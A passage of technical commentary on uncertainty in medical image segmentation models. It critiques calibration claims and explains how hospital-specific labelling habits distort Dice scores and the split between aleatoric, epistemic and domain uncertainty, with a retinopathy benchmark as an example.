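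The ablations cover only familiar datasets and don't include a version with fixed variances. Li, Xu and colleagues infer good calibration from maps in which uncertainty is highest along the lesion's edge. Edges are often ambiguous, but a model can be most uncertain there and still give probabilities that are far too high or too low. The study therefore supports a small gain in accuracy but gives no firm evidence about calibration or referral.

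### When labelling habits look like noise

Doctors at different hospitals may outline the same organ differently, which affects both accuracy and uncertainty. Suppose a model perfectly reproduces the training hospital's outlines of a round organ. If the new hospital's doctors draw the radius 1% larger, the Dice score falls by about 1 point, and if they draw it 6% larger, by about 6 points. These drops are as large as many of the gains above, even though the model has made no mistake by the training hospital's standard.

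The effect on uncertainty depends on whether the network can distinguish the hospitals' scans. Suppose hospital A's labels always exclude a blurry band at the edge of the prostate and hospital B's always include it. If the two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans that look alike, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 that a pixel in the band is labelled prostate. Every well-trained network in an ensemble would predict this. The entropy split would therefore give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though the labels contain no randomness, because each hospital follows a fixed rule.

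The result would be the same if every doctor at both hospitals decided at random, so pooled labels can't separate a site effect from ordinary noise. The three-way split with a hidden domain variable can separate them if the developer records the hospital and trains a separate prediction for each. The whole bit of uncertainty is then domain uncertainty when each hospital has a fixed rule, and aleatoric uncertainty when the doctors decide at random.

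If the scanners leave visible traces in the images, a flexible network may instead learn to recognise the hospital and confidently apply that hospital's rule. The uncertainty estimate then no longer reflects the disagreement between hospitals. Given a scan from a third hospital, the network may confidently follow the rule of whichever source hospital's scans it resembles, and a referral system would miss the resulting errors.

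The retinopathy results may contain such an effect. The ordinary network's area under the ROC curve was 87.4% on the American images and 92.2% on the Indian ones, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.2%. It ranked the Indian images better but mislabelled a larger share of them, which would happen if Indian graders used a different threshold between mild and moderate disease. New cameras or a different mix of patients could also produce this pattern by shifting the predicted probabilities, so the cause can't be determined from the benchmark.

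Separating these explanations would require doctors from both places to label the same images. If two doctors at one hospital disagree on 5% of the pixels near an outline, and doctors from different hospitals disagree on 20%, most of the disagreement between hospitals comes from local habits. A model's aleatoric estimate should then match the disagreement within a hospital, and its domain estimate should match the additional disagreement between hospitals.
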